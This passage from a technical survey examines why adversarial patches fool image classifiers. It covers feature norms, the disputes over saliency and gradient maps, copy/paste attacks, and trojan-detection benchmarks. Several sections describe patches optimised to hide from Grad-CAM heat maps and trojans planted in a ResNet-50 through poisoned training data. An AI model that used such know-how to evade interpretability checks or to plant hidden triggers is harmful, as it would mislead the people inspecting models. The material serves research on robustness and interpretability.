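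Long vectors may also help patches fool vision transformers, through the attention step. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Defending Against Universal Patch Attacks by Restricting Token Attention in Vision Transformers* that patches usually produce tile vectors with large norms in the early layers. These vectors then receive abnormally large attention weights, which pass their content on to other tiles. Limiting the weights made the networks more robust on ImageNet.

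### Patches trained to disturb the whole map

If a patch's influence stays local because of the network's structure, it should stay local even when the attacker tries to spread it. Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Carpet-bombing patch*, made a patch whose objective ignores the classifier's answer and only rewards changes to the feature map outside the patch:

$$\arg\max_{\delta} \; \sum_{k} \left\| \big( f_k(x') - f_k(x) \big) \odot m \right\|_2$$

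Here $f_k$ is the grid of values from filter $k$ in the last layer, and the mask $m$ is 0 at the patch and 1 elsewhere. Labarbarie and colleagues used a patch 50 pixels wide, covering about 5% of the picture, and kept it in the top left corner during both optimisation and testing. On 10,000 pictures they had not used to make the patch, it cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.06% to 0.69%. An ordinary patch attack aimed at the classifier's answer cut accuracy to 0.17%, so disturbing the features was almost as damaging.

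The heat maps still showed the largest changes close to the patch. A faint pattern optimised for the same purpose but covering the whole picture caused changes throughout the maps. Its effect on the feature norms was about eight times smaller, and accuracy fell only to 16.13%. This fits the theory's prediction that a patch has a very strong local effect.

The experiment is less decisive than it looks, because optimisation would favour a concentrated change even if a wide one were possible. For each filter, the objective takes the square root of the summed squared changes, so a change of 10 in one cell scores 10, while the same total spread evenly over 25 cells scores 2. An objective that rewarded the number of changed cells would be a better test.

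The changes were also concentrated in certain filters. Labarbarie and colleagues recorded the 50 filters that changed most in each of 1,000 pictures and found that the patch repeatedly affected a limited set, about 13% of the total. The patch lowered ResNet-18's accuracy only from 70.14% to 62.99%, and the strong effect around the patch almost disappeared. The faint pattern lowered ResNet-18's accuracy to 33.19%. They then directed the patch at the filters that the faint pattern had changed most. The patch did change those filters, but it worked no better on ResNet-18.

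Similar patches did less damage to systems that make separate decisions for different parts of a picture. A patch that covered about 6% of the picture and did not overlap any objects lowered the object detector YOLOv2's score on the standard measure of detection accuracy from 72.77 to 59.04. This test used a different model, pictures and measure from the ResNet-50 test, so the comparison is only suggestive. But the result is what we would expect if most of the damage is local, because a detector can still find an object far from the patch, while a classifier has to combine the whole picture into one answer.

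## Is the patch the most salient thing in the image?

It depends on what "salient" means. The patch causes the wrong label, and Yu and colleagues found that it also produces unusually long feature vectors in ResNet-50. But the pixels where a small change would most easily restore the right label often lie outside the patch. An attacker can also design a patch that barely shows up on a heat map of the network's decision.

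### The explanation of Brown and colleagues

In 2017 Brown and colleagues suggested that a classifier trained with one correct label per image learns to find the most salient item in it, and that the patch works by "producing inputs much more salient than objects in the real world".

"Adversarial Patch" presents the claim that the patch is the most salient thing in the image as a belief, and reports no experiment to test it. It also doesn't define "salient". The word could describe the item that contributes most to the network's output, or the item whose pixels the output is most sensitive to. These can be different items, and much of the later disagreement comes from this ambiguity.

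### Repairing a patched picture

Karmon and colleagues tested the explanation in 2018 by trying to undo the attack. They took a patched picture and changed its pixels until Inception v3 stopped making the mistake:

1. Compute the gradient of the original class's score with respect to every pixel in the picture, including the patch.
2. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that favours the original class.
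3. Repeat until the network returns to the original class.
4. Add up the absolute sizes of the steps at each pixel.

The result is a map of where the repair took place. A variant moved the picture away from the target class instead of towards the original one.

The maps varied from picture to picture. For a killer whale that the network had labelled "baseball", much of the repair was inside the patch, but much of it also strengthened features of the whale's body. For a sports car labelled "iPod" with 98% confidence, the repair strengthened the front of the car and left the patch almost unchanged.

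Karmon and colleagues then measured this on a larger scale. They made repair maps for all 2,800 pictures from their tests of universal patches in the bottom right corner, half of them with network-domain patches and half with image-domain ones. In each map they looked for the most active window of 42 by 42 pixels, the size of the patch, and checked whether it overlapped the patch. They ranked the windows either by their largest single value or by the sum of their values. These are the shares of pictures in which the most active window overlapped the patch:

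| Patch | Direction of the repair | Ranked by largest value | Ranked by sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network-domain | towards the original class | 0.4% | 0.15% |
| Network-domain | away from the target class | 0.5% | 0.13% |
| Image-domain | towards the original class | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Image-domain | away from the target class | 0.7% | 5.2% |

They concluded that the network may fail to locate the patch, and that this contradicts the explanation of Brown and colleagues.

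Their table doesn't include a chance level, but we can calculate one. A window of 42 pixels can take 299 − 42 + 1 = 258 positions along each side of the picture, and 42 of those overlap a patch in the corner. A randomly placed window therefore overlaps the patch with probability

$$\left( \frac{42}{258} \right)^2 \approx 2.7\%$$

That is about 37 of the 1,400 pictures behind each figure. Six of the eight figures correspond to between 2 and 10 pictures, far below chance. The other two, for image-domain patches ranked by sum, correspond to about 75 pictures, or twice the chance level. (The chance level for the largest single value is slightly different, because many windows contain the same pixel, but it is at least 2%, the patch's share of the picture.)

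Random placement is also a less fair baseline than the same measurement on the unpatched pictures, which Karmon and colleagues don't report. The main object is usually not in a corner, and the gradient map of an ordinary photograph tends to be most active on the object, so the most active window would probably miss the corner most of the time even without a patch. The figures below chance may therefore mean only that the patch was no more noticeable in the gradients than an ordinary corner. The figures of about 5% suggest that image-domain patches did attract some of the gradient, although the most active window usually lay elsewhere.

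The test has two other limits. It records only the top-ranked window, so a patch that ranks second counts the same as one with no activity at all. It also seems to include failed attacks. Image-domain patches left the original class in first place in about 21% of trials, and it is unclear what a repair towards the original class means for an image that still has the right label.

### Cause, sensitivity and display

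There are three separate questions: what caused the wrong label, where a small change would most easily reverse it, and what a heat map shows.

We can test whether the patch changed the label by removing it. The patched image differs from the original only inside the patch, so if the label changes, the patch caused the change, whatever a gradient map highlights. Measurements of feature norms show how the patch does this, because the abnormally strong features appear at its position. In this sense, Brown and colleagues were right that the patch is more salient to the network than the real objects.

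The repair maps concern sensitivity. A gradient describes what happens to the output if a pixel changes slightly, and this can be very different from what happens if the whole patch disappears. Suppose the score of the target class is

$$T(a, b) = 10\,(1 - e^{-a}) + 0.5\,b$$

where $a$ is the strength of the pattern in the patch and $b$ the strength of some feature elsewhere in the picture. At $a = 5$ and $b = 1$, removing the patch lowers the score by 9.93, while removing the other feature lowers it by only 0.5. But the slope with respect to $a$ is 0.07, and the slope with respect to $b$ is 0.5. A gradient map would therefore mark the other feature as about seven times as important as the patch, even though the patch contributes about twenty times as much.

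We might expect an optimised patch to have small gradients, because once it is fully optimised, no further small change raises the target's score on average over the training images. The average gradient is then zero if the pixel values have no limits, but if the attacker clips them to the valid range, some pixels will be stuck at 0 or 1 while the gradient still pushes them outward. Clipping could therefore explain why, when the windows were ranked by sum, image-domain patches attracted far more of the gradient than network-domain ones. This is a guess, because Karmon and colleagues stopped optimising as soon as the patch was good enough, possibly long before it was fully optimised.

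They also inferred from their maps that such a patch may be hard to defend against because the network doesn't register it as the source of the error. That doesn't follow if the patch is easy to find by other means, such as looking for unusually strong features.

### Patches that stay off the heat map

Heat maps raise a different problem. *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, which Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash first posted in 2018, studies Grad-CAM, a popular method for showing which regions of a picture support a class. Grad-CAM takes the feature map of a late layer and computes how much each filter matters to the logit $z_y$ of the class in question, averaged over the map's $N$ cells. It then uses these averages as weights to add up the filters' values in each cell:

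$$\beta_k = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{c} \frac{\partial z_y}{\partial f_{c,k}}, \qquad G_c = \max\Big(0, \; \sum_k \beta_k f_{c,k}\Big)$$

Here $f_{c,k}$ is the value of filter $k$ at cell $c$, and $G_c$ is the heat at that cell. The method drops negative values and enlarges the map to the size of the picture.

The heat map usually locates an ordinary patch correctly. In VGG19, 76.3% of the heat for the target class fell on patches 64 pixels wide, though they covered only 8.2% of the picture. This suggests that the patch dominates the evidence for the target class, as Brown and colleagues expected.

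Subramanya and colleagues then added a penalty to the attacker's objective:

$$\min_{\delta} \left[ -\log \Pr(t \mid x') + \lambda \sum_{c \,\in\, \text{patch}} \hat{G}_c \right]$$

$\hat{G}$ is the heat map for the target class $t$, rescaled so that all its values add up to 1, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The optimisation now looks for a patch that produces the target label but leaves little heat at its own location. These are the results for ordinary patches and for patches made with the penalty, each made for a single picture:

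| Network | Pictures given the target label, ordinary → with penalty | Heat on the patch, ordinary → with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19, ImageNet | 99.98% → 77.9% | 76.3% → 6.8% |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 100% → 90.3% | 61.9% → 8.2% |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 99.9% → 93.6% | 71.3% → 5.3% |
| VGG19 trained for accurate heat maps, PASCAL VOC | 94.3% → 94.7% | 37.9% → 3.2% |

The network in the last row had learned from object outlines in PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs of 20 kinds of object, to produce better Grad-CAM maps, but this training did not protect it from the patch.

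An unusually cold area on the map could also reveal a patch. Subramanya and colleagues therefore designed patches to increase the heat in a different corner of the picture, which made the maps more even. The patch then held 15.0% of the heat and still produced the target label in 83.5% of pictures.

The patch can cause the label without showing up on the map. In ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, which average their last feature map, the weight $\beta_k$ is the final layer's weight for filter $k$, divided by $N$. The heat at a cell is then proportional to the cell's contribution to the class's logit, if that contribution is positive. The map is therefore accurate about the cells, but a patch 64 pixels wide influences more than the four cells it covers, so the optimisation can move the evidence for the target class into neighbouring cells. It can also lower the logit of the true class, which a heat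 map for the target class doesn't show. Subramanya and colleagues did not measure how much each effect contributes.

They also checked whether the patches stayed hidden from another method, which slides a small black box over the picture and records how much the score falls at each position. On the network trained for accurate heat maps, ordinary patches had 80.4% of the heat on this measure. The patches made to avoid Grad-CAM had 31.6%, still nearly four times their share of the area. The method covers only a small part of the patch at a time, so a pattern that still works with a piece missing will look less important than it is.

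The penalty also works for universal patches. Subramanya and colleagues made one patch for each of the 20 classes in PASCAL VOC and tested them on new pictures. With the penalty, no patch had more than 3.7% of the heat. Nineteen of the 20 produced their target label in at least 84.5% of pictures, while the patch for "cow" did so in only 34.3%.

The ordinary universal patches in this test had about 70% of the heat on average, but the "bus" patch had 0.0% and the "potted plant" patch 1.1%. Nobody had designed these two to avoid the heat map, and they produced their target labels in 92.6% and 98.7% of pictures. This fits Karmon and colleagues' observation that the gradients sometimes do not highlight a patch at all, and it means that a clean heat map is not evidence that a picture contains no patch.

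### Later tests of heat maps

Because a patch is a known cause of a known error, researchers have used patches to test methods meant to show which parts of an input matter. In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) placed two optimised patches on a background of random noise. They optimised one to raise the score of class A, and the other to raise the score of class B without affecting the score of class A, whether or not the first patch was present. A good saliency map for class A should not highlight the second patch.

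Khakzar and colleagues compared nine methods on 1,000 such pictures, scoring each by how much heat it put on the irrelevant patch, where lower is better. Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction, had the best score at 0.047. Grad-CAM scored 0.135 and plain gradients scored 0.835. The scale is not entirely clear, because they define the score as a share of the total but report 1.03 for one method. The ranking is probably more reliable than the individual numbers.

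This is a reason to trust Grad-CAM more than gradient maps for ordinary patches. The gradient maps in this test gave too much weight to an irrelevant patch, whereas those of Karmon and colleagues gave too little to the patch that caused the error. Together, the tests suggest that gradient size is a poor measure of a region's contribution.

Another experiment used a single patch and had each method produce a heat map for a class that the patch did not affect. Most methods highlighted the patch anyway, and Grad-CAM was the clearest exception. A heat map can therefore highlight the patch because it is the only distinctive thing in the image, even if it adds no evidence for that class.

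The same work shows a limit of the removal test. Khakzar and colleagues made pairs of patches in which either patch alone was enough to produce the full score. Removing one patch leaves the score unchanged, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters. If a scene contains two stickers, the test has to remove both to be informative.

Methods that hide parts of the picture have done relatively well in other tests too. *EIS IV A Spotlight on Feature Attribution Saliency*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared 16 methods on networks that contained trojans. An attacker builds a trojan into a network during training so that the network responds to a particular trigger. The trigger is not an adversarial patch, but researchers again know which pixels caused the output. Only the 2013 method, which covers one region at a time and measures how the output changes, consistently came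 closer to the trigger's true location than a blank map did. A blank map is hard to beat because it scores well whenever the trigger is small, and the post notes that a map can be informative without beating it.

In *Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations in deep audio and image classifiers*, Hoedt, Praher and colleagues (2022) got poor results even from LIME, which hides random combinations of segments and fits a simple model to the changes in output. They attacked a network that detects singing in music, then kept only the changes in the three segments that LIME ranked highest. These changes were enough to change the label in only 32% or 41% of cases, depending on the direction of the attack. Picking the segments that the attack had changed most worked better. The attacks made small changes that could be spread over the whole input, and such changes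 are harder to locate than a patch. Hoedt and colleagues report that LIME did better than two gradient methods when Göpfert and colleagues confined the changes to one region of an image.

Gradient maps can still help find patches. *Jujutsu* (2021), which describes a defence, reports that the most active point of a gradient map can miss the patch, but that averaging the map over small neighbourhoods first makes it possible to locate the patch. Similarly, Karmon and colleagues found image-domain patches about eight times as often when they ranked windows by the sum of their values as when they ranked them by their largest value.

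Hayes's defence (2018) looks for dense regions of large gradients and hides them. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) gives its reported accuracy as 63% against patches 42 pixels wide, the size Karmon and colleagues used. That figure would be hard to explain if gradients rarely marked the patch. But Hayes tested a different network, VGG19, on only 400 pictures with untargeted attacks, so the results don't directly contradict those of Karmon and colleagues. Attackers who knew about the defence could defeat it. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) adds that in a picture without a patch, a map of these gradients marks the real object, so a large gradient doesn't distinguish a patch from an object.

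### Does having one label per picture matter?

The strong features support only part of Brown and colleagues' explanation. Brown and colleagues also claimed that the patch works because the network was trained with only one correct label per picture. A direct test would be to train the same network twice, once with one label per picture and once with all the correct labels, and compare how easily a patch fools each version. Neither Brown and colleagues nor Karmon and colleagues did this.

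The PASCAL VOC experiments give indirect evidence. Pictures in that collection can show several of the 20 kinds of object, and ordinary universal patches still put their target class first in at least 92.6% of pictures. This suggests that patches don't work only on networks trained on ImageNet's one-label task. But the measure records only which class ranked first. A network that can report several labels might rank "bus" first because of the patch and still report a dog that is in the picture.

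That difference matters for Brown and colleagues' prediction that a patch would not affect an object detector's other labels. Labarbarie and colleagues measured a drop in YOLOv2's score, which counts against the simplest form of that prediction. But they had optimised their patch to disturb features rather than to look like a particular class, so a targeted toaster patch might do less damage to the other labels.

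## What does the pattern in the patch depict?

An optimised patch often looks like a small, distorted version of the class it targets. The toaster sticker has toaster-like shapes, and Karmon and colleagues noted that Brown and colleagues' 2017 patches resemble their targets to some extent. But resemblance can't fully explain why the patches work, because an ordinary photograph of the target class makes a very weak patch.

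### What people see in patches

Karmon and colleagues recognised features of the target class in many of their patches, including fur, eyes, beaks and overall shape. They say a patch can look like a miniature version of its target. The likeness was clearest in the image-domain patches. Their objective doesn't reward a patch for looking like anything to a person, so the resemblance presumably comes from what the network learned from its training photographs.

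This evidence is informal, because Karmon and colleagues judged the likeness by eye and knew which class each patch targeted. In 2021 Casper and colleagues pointed out that recognising a class's features is a very different task for someone who already knows which class to look for. A fairer test would show people unlabelled patches and ask what the patches depict, but neither founding paper includes such a test.

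The resemblance may arise because a universal pattern has to work on many pictures. Park, Wei and colleagues studied this in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021), using faint patterns that cover the whole image. They used the same method to compute patterns for single pictures and for many pictures at once, and tested them mainly on a ResNet-18 that sorts pictures into ten broad groups. The single-picture patterns looked like noise even when magnified. In the universal ones, the researchers could make out birds, the heads of dogs and cats, and the outlines of cars.

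They also cut 64 random windows, each 80 pixels wide, out of a universal pattern and tested each one on its own. The target was easiest to recognise in the windows that produced the target label most often, so the recognisable parts account for much of the pattern's effect. A single-picture pattern did no better than chance once it was shifted more than eight pixels, while a universal one kept some of its effect. Karmon and colleagues had seen a similar contrast in their patches.

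### A photograph of the target is a weak patch

Brown and colleagues' optimised patches worked much better than the toaster picture used as a control, so looking like a toaster does not fully explain why the patches work.

Casper and colleagues measured the same thing on ResNet-50 in 2021 by pasting resized photographs of the target class into other pictures. The network gave the target a mean confidence of 0.0024, or 0.0018 when they pasted crops from the centre of such photographs instead. Confidence spread evenly over the 1,000 classes would give each class 0.001, so the photographs had almost no effect.

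A network that labels a picture of a small toaster beside a large banana as a banana isn't making a mistake, since most people would do the same. A small photograph of a toaster supplies only the ordinary amount of evidence for its class. Optimisation can produce a patch that supplies more evidence from the same area, because it may exaggerate or repeat any feature that raises the score, whether or not a real toaster could look like that. This reading agrees with the unusually long feature vectors that Yu and colleagues measured.

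Natural pictures work better as patches in easier conditions. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, pasted crops from the target class into pictures of classes that the network already tended to confuse with it. Of the crops that were most effective in an initial screening, 10.4% produced the target label on at least half of the pictures. The crops were 100 pixels wide in a picture 256 pixels wide, or about 15% of the area, compared with 6.25% for the patches in the 2021 tests. The network was also different, a ResNet-18, so the two tests differ in several ways. Together they suggest that an ordinary picture can sometimes produce the target label if it is large, well chosen and from a class close to the true one, and that it almost never does otherwise.

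### Universal patterns as features

The idea that the pattern supplies its own evidence has some support from research on faint universal perturbations. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, compared the logits that a network computes for a picture $a$, a pattern $b$ and their sum $c = a + b$. They treated all the logits for an input as one long vector $L$ and measured how closely two such vectors follow each other with the correlation coefficient

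$$r(L_a, L_c) = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(L_a, L_c)}{\sigma_{L_a} \, \sigma_{L_c}}$$

which is 1 for a perfect linear relation and 0 for none. If $L_c$ correlates strongly with $L_b$ and weakly with $L_a$, the pattern decides the output.

Zhang and colleagues first checked the measure on VGG19 by adding pairs of ordinary photographs. In 445 of 1,000 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and in 96% of those cases it was the photograph whose logits correlated more strongly with the sum's. They then took a photograph and added a universal pattern that targeted "sea lion." The correlation between the photograph's logits and the sum's fell to about zero, while the pattern's logits correlated much more strongly with the sum's. They concluded that the pattern contains the dominant features and that the photograph acts like noise.

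Patterns made for a single picture behaved the opposite way. The logits for the sum were closer to the photograph's than to the pattern's, and the network responded to the pattern alone as it would to noise. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to such a pattern forming features of the target only in combination with its picture. This would also explain why Karmon and colleagues' single-image patches failed on another picture unless a border of the original was moved with them.

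If photographs act only as noise to a universal pattern, the attacker shouldn't need the network's own training data. Zhang and colleagues tested this for eight target classes. Patterns they optimised on three unrelated collections of photographs did almost as well as patterns optimised on ImageNet. Plain white images and random noise worked less well, so the backgrounds need some of the variety of real photographs.

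The sea-lion patterns contain shapes that look like sea lions on close inspection. A pattern made on VGG19 caused that network to label 75.6% of images "sea lion". The rate was 44.5% in VGG16, a close relative, and at most 0.02% in the three networks with other designs. If the visible shapes caused most of the effect, the other networks should have responded to them as well, so some of the effect must come from details that only similar networks use.

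These experiments used faint patterns added to the whole image. A patch can show a recognisable feature much more strongly, so it might depend less on details that only one network uses, but the correlations of Zhang and colleagues don't test that.

### Features that people do not notice

Some researchers explain adversarial examples by saying that networks use real regularities in photographs that people overlook. Park and colleagues build on one such framework, from Ilyas and colleagues (2019). In this framework, a feature is any property of an image that a function can compute. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and a useful feature is non-robust if a small change to the image can reverse that correlation. A network that relies on non-robust features will be accurate on ordinary pictures but easy to fool.

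Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by training a network on labels that look wrong:

1. Take a training picture and choose a target class at random.
2. Add a faint pattern, computed for that picture, that makes an existing network report the target class.
3. Replace the picture's true label with the target class.
4. Train a new network on the altered pictures and test it on ordinary ones.

To a person, the labels in this training set look unrelated to the pictures. The new network can learn only from the faint patterns, so if it classifies ordinary pictures well, the patterns must contain features that also occur in real photographs.

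Park and colleagues repeated this with both kinds of pattern. Networks trained on single-picture patterns reached up to 74.5% accuracy on ordinary pictures, while those trained on universal patterns reached 23.2%. Guessing would give about 10%. Accuracy fell as they optimised each pattern over more pictures, from 57.4% with 8 pictures to 34.3% with 16 and 21.8% with 32.

A universal pattern is therefore easier for people to recognise but contains less of the subtle signal that helps a network classify real photographs. Requiring one pattern to work across images seems to leave only a few strong, crude features. This finding applies to patches by analogy at most, because a patch isn't limited to non-robust features. It can use the full colour range to show a clearly visible eye, which no small change would remove.

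Texture may well be one of these crude features. Geirhos and colleagues (2018) reported that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture over shape, and a small patch has room for a piece of fur but not for a life-sized animal. Casper and colleagues give the example of the mimic octopus, which copies the banded pattern of a sea snake but not its shape. ResNet-50 classified a photograph of the octopus as a sea snake.

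Patches don't depict only texture, since Karmon and colleagues also saw overall shapes in theirs. The textured squares of Yang and colleagues worked just as well on a network trained to rely on shape, so a network doesn't need a bias towards texture to be fooled by a texture.

### Patches drawn by an image generator

A pattern optimised pixel by pixel is hard to describe, so it is hard to say what the classifier responded to. Casper and colleagues (2021) therefore optimised the internal state of BigGAN, a network that generates realistic pictures. Each layer of a generator turns a grid of activations into a more detailed one, and the last layer outputs a picture. Casper and colleagues added a perturbation $\delta$ to the activations of one internal layer and passed the result through the remaining layers. The attacker can no longer set each pixel separately, but changing $\delta$ alters shapes,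 colours and textures of the kind the generator learned to produce.

They used this in three ways. A patch attack pastes a generated square into a photograph. A region attack changes a square column of activations while the generator is producing a whole image, so that the altered feature blends into the scene. A generalised patch attack cuts out the tenth of the pixels that a region attack changed most and pastes this irregular shape into other photographs. Patch attacks could cover a sixteenth of the image, and the other two kinds an eighth. The plain patch attacks were generally the most successful.

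The group wanted patches that a person could describe but that didn't simply show the target class. In slightly simplified form, they minimised

$$\mathbb{E}_{x, t, l} \big[ \mathcal{L}(C(x'), y_t) \big] + \lambda_1 TV(p) + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_D(p) + \lambda_3 H(C'(p)) - \lambda_4 \mathcal{L}(C'(p), y_t)$$

Here $p$ is the patch that the generator draws from $\delta$, $x'$ is the patched picture, and $\mathcal{L}(C(x'), y_t)$ is the error of the attacked network $C$ measured against the target class $y_t$. The average runs over pictures, transformations and locations. $TV$ is the familiar penalty on roughness. The other three terms make up the disguise:

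- $\mathcal{L}_D$ is small when the discriminator, a network trained to tell generated pictures from real ones, scores the patch as real.
- $H$ is the entropy of a second classifier $C'$, which is small when $C'$ puts nearly all its confidence in one class. This favours patches that look like some definite thing.
- The last term has a minus sign, so it favours patches that $C'$ does not assign to the target.

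Casper and colleagues let the optimisation determine the disguise. They used networks trained to resist adversarial examples as $C'$ because these produced patches that were easier to interpret.

They then compared seven methods on ResNet-50. One used the generator and every disguise term, five left out at least one of these, and the last was a version of Brown and colleagues' pixel-level method. For each method, they made patches with random target classes until 250 had passed the disguise test, in which the network sees the patch alone. They pasted each of these patches into 100 photographs and averaged the network's confidence in the target class. The pixel-level patches were the least effective, and only two methods had a smaller share of patches pass the disguise test.

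The disguise test may have weakened the pixel-level patches. If an ordinary toaster patch works by containing strong evidence for "toaster", the network will often label it "toaster" when it appears alone, and the test would discard it. The 250 patches that passed would be the ones with the least visible evidence. The comparison shows which method is better at making disguised patches, but it is much weaker evidence of which makes the strongest attack.

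The disguises were also imperfect. One patch for the target "pufferfish" clearly depicts a crane, and the network classified it as a crane at full size. But Casper and colleagues noted that the crane has colours and markings like a pufferfish's. They suggest that when the patch shrinks to a small part of a photograph, the bird's fine details fade and the markings become more prominent. A patch can therefore depict different things at different sizes, and a person looking at an enlarged patch may describe something that was not in the network's input during the attack.

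Few of these patches worked on a network that wasn't used to make them. Casper and colleagues optimised some on seven other networks, including a vision transformer, and tested them on ResNet-50. Many failed, but for a sizable fraction, ResNet-50's mean confidence in the target class was above 0.1.

### The copy/paste test

Even a patch full of recognisable objects may work through some detail that people don't notice. To find out whether the visible content matters, Casper and colleagues replaced the patch with a photograph of what it seemed to show. This is a copy/paste attack, in which one natural image pasted into another causes a predictable mistake. In their procedure, they

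1. chose a source class and a target class, such as "bee" and "fly";
2. optimised patches, without the disguise terms, that make pictures of the source class look like the target to the network;
3. looked through the patches for anything that resembled a natural object;
4. pasted photographs of that object into pictures of the source class and recorded the network's output.

The patches that made the classifier mistake bees for flies contained coloured circles, which reminded the researchers of traffic lights. In their main example, ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a bee as "bee" with 55% confidence, but as "fly" with 97% confidence after they pasted in a traffic light. Adding a blue object could also change the classification of an Indian elephant to "African elephant".

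A successful copy/paste attack is better evidence of what a patch depicts than a plausible description is. The researchers predicted from the patch that a natural object would cause a particular mistake, and an unoptimised photograph of that object then caused it. A hidden pattern in the patch's pixels can't have caused that mistake, since the pasted photograph doesn't contain those pixels.

But the test has limits. For each attack, Casper and colleagues show the six pictures, out of 50, on which the target's confidence rose most, so the examples don't show how often the attack works. For most attacks, they tried up to ten natural pictures. A person interpreted the patches, and someone else might have seen balloons instead of traffic lights. The network was also unsure about the bee to begin with, and a fly is a similar insect, so a smaller change in confidence was enough than an unrelated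 class would have needed.

A better control would be to paste many unrelated objects into the same pictures, because covering part of a bee, or adding any bright object, might be enough to make the network report "fly". The 2022 paper counts three of the four attacks as successful. The fourth, which added patches to pictures of traffic lights, did not reliably make the network report "fly".

Casper and colleagues cite earlier copy/paste attacks. *Activation Atlas* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) collected pictures of the visual features that a network had learned and compared those the network associated with a source class and a target class. The differences suggested which objects to paste. Mu and Andreas (2020) and Hernandez and colleagues (2022) described individual units in a network and looked for units that supported the wrong class. These two methods find mistakes but can't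 search for a way to make the network mistake one chosen class for another.

To compare their method with the first of these approaches, Casper and colleagues generated pictures that maximise the logit of a single class and looked for the same clues. They found little sign of traffic lights in the pictures for "fly", and no more blue in those for "African elephant" than in those for "Indian elephant". They attribute the difference to the patches having been optimised on pictures of bees. A patch made this way shows what makes the classifier mistake a bee for a fly, while a picture that maximises "fly" shows only what is typical of flies. The comparison was informal, since the same group built both methods and judged the pictures by eye.

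### Searching for copy/paste attacks automatically

The 2022 paper removes the person from the search. Its method, called SNAFUE, uses generated patches as a guide to a collection of about a quarter of a million natural images:

1. Make 30 generated patches for a pair of classes and keep the ten strongest.
2. Run them and all the natural images through the attacked network, and record the averaged features just before its last layer.
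3. Pick the 300 natural images whose features point most nearly in the same direction as those of a generated patch, leaving out any image for which the target is among the network's top ten classes.
4. Paste each of the 300 into 50 pictures of the source class, and keep the ten that raise the target's confidence most.

With this method, Casper and colleagues found working attacks for all nine successful ImageNet examples they knew of, including three from Carter and colleagues. They then ran it on 5,000 pairs of classes, using each ImageNet class as a source and the five classes the network most often confused it with as targets. Many of the results are easy to describe. The network labelled an envelope as a carton when a cat was in the picture, and a bicycle for two as a tricycle when a young child was in the picture. Black and white birds pushed the label towards "killer whale", and parallel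 lines pushed it towards "spatula".

Casper and colleagues trace some of these errors to the training photographs, in which cats may often appear with cartons. Others probably come from the way the network represents images, since it may encode a black and white bird and a killer whale similarly.

Few of the attacks were reliable. Of the 50,000 natural images that the search selected, 6.9% produced the target label on at least half of the source pictures, compared with 10.4% of crops showing the target class itself. The method still has some value, because we learn nothing new about the network's mistakes from an image of the target class.

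The method almost always failed for unrelated classes. Casper and colleagues tried to turn ten kinds of clothing into ten kinds of traffic-related object, because a car's vision system that makes such mistakes might miss a pedestrian. The generated patches usually worked on more than half of the pictures. Only one of the 1,000 natural images worked on that many, though 54% worked on at least one.

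The search picked natural images whose features resembled the patch's, but these images had little of its effect on the classifier. One explanation is that the search compares only the direction of the feature vectors, not their length, so a photograph may contain the right kind of feature but far less of it than the patch does. Another is that the collection didn't include the right object, a limit that Casper and colleagues acknowledge. Either way, a description such as "coloured circles" captures only part of what makes a patch work.

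Some results were uninformative for other reasons. To turn a hippopotamus into an Indian elephant, the search selected pictures of African elephants, which is an unsurprising mistake. In another case, the selected pictures had nothing obvious in common. For two similar breeds of dog, the pictures shared brown animals, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, so it was unclear which of these mattered.

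Casper and colleagues also tried to automate the interpretation with an image-captioning model and the version of ChatGPT available in 2022. The captions mentioned the cats and the children but not the black and white colouring, and they had no common theme for the parallel lines.

### Patches as debugging tools

To measure whether patches help people find a network's faults, researchers need to know the faults in advance. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 by altering a small share of its training data. Four were triggered by a pasted patch, such as a smiley face that made the network classify the image as "bullfrog". Another four were triggered by a style applied to the whole image, such as wood grain. The last four were triggered by an ordinary object already in the photograph, such as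 a fork, which made the network classify the image as "cicada".

Nine tools then generated pictures meant to reveal each trigger, and volunteers had to pick the true trigger from eight options. A separate group of 100 people saw each tool's pictures, and another 100 saw the pictures from all nine tools. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

On average, no tool helped people find the trigger more than half of the time. The best individual methods were SNAFUE and the two kinds of generator-made patch. Pixel-level patches like those of Brown and colleagues ranked between the best and worst groups. People scored highest when they saw the pictures from all the tools together, but the margin was not statistically significant. No tool helped with the style trojans, which is unsurprising for patches, since a style affects the whole picture and a patch covers only part of it.

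SNAFUE may have had an unfair advantage, because the collection of natural images described in the 2022 paper includes four trojan triggers. The search could therefore have returned one of those triggers, which someone looking for an unknown fault wouldn't have in their collection.

Casper and colleagues note that planted trojans may be much easier to find than real faults, because training creates a particularly strong link between the trigger and the label. They also warn that a poor score doesn't prove a tool is useless, since the benchmark has only 12 trojans and one multiple-choice format.

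A later competition used the same benchmark. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that the entries set a new record, but that it was still difficult to help people diagnose trojans reliably. One entry, described in *TextCAVs* (2024), doesn't depend on patches. It ranks written concepts by how strongly each one pushes the network towards a class. It came third, and its makers used it to identify all four of the competition's secret trojans. A list of words may be more useful than a strange picture when a few words can describe the fault.

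A patch can prove that a network has a weakness, because anyone can paste it into an image and check the label, but it can't show that the network has no others. In tests of SNAFUE on 100 pairs of classes, the natural images it found worked about equally well whether it started from 4 generated patches or as many as 64. Casper and colleagues attribute this to redundancy among the patches, and note that redundant patches may miss some of the ways a network confuses two classes.

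## Do patches fool the classifiers in use today?

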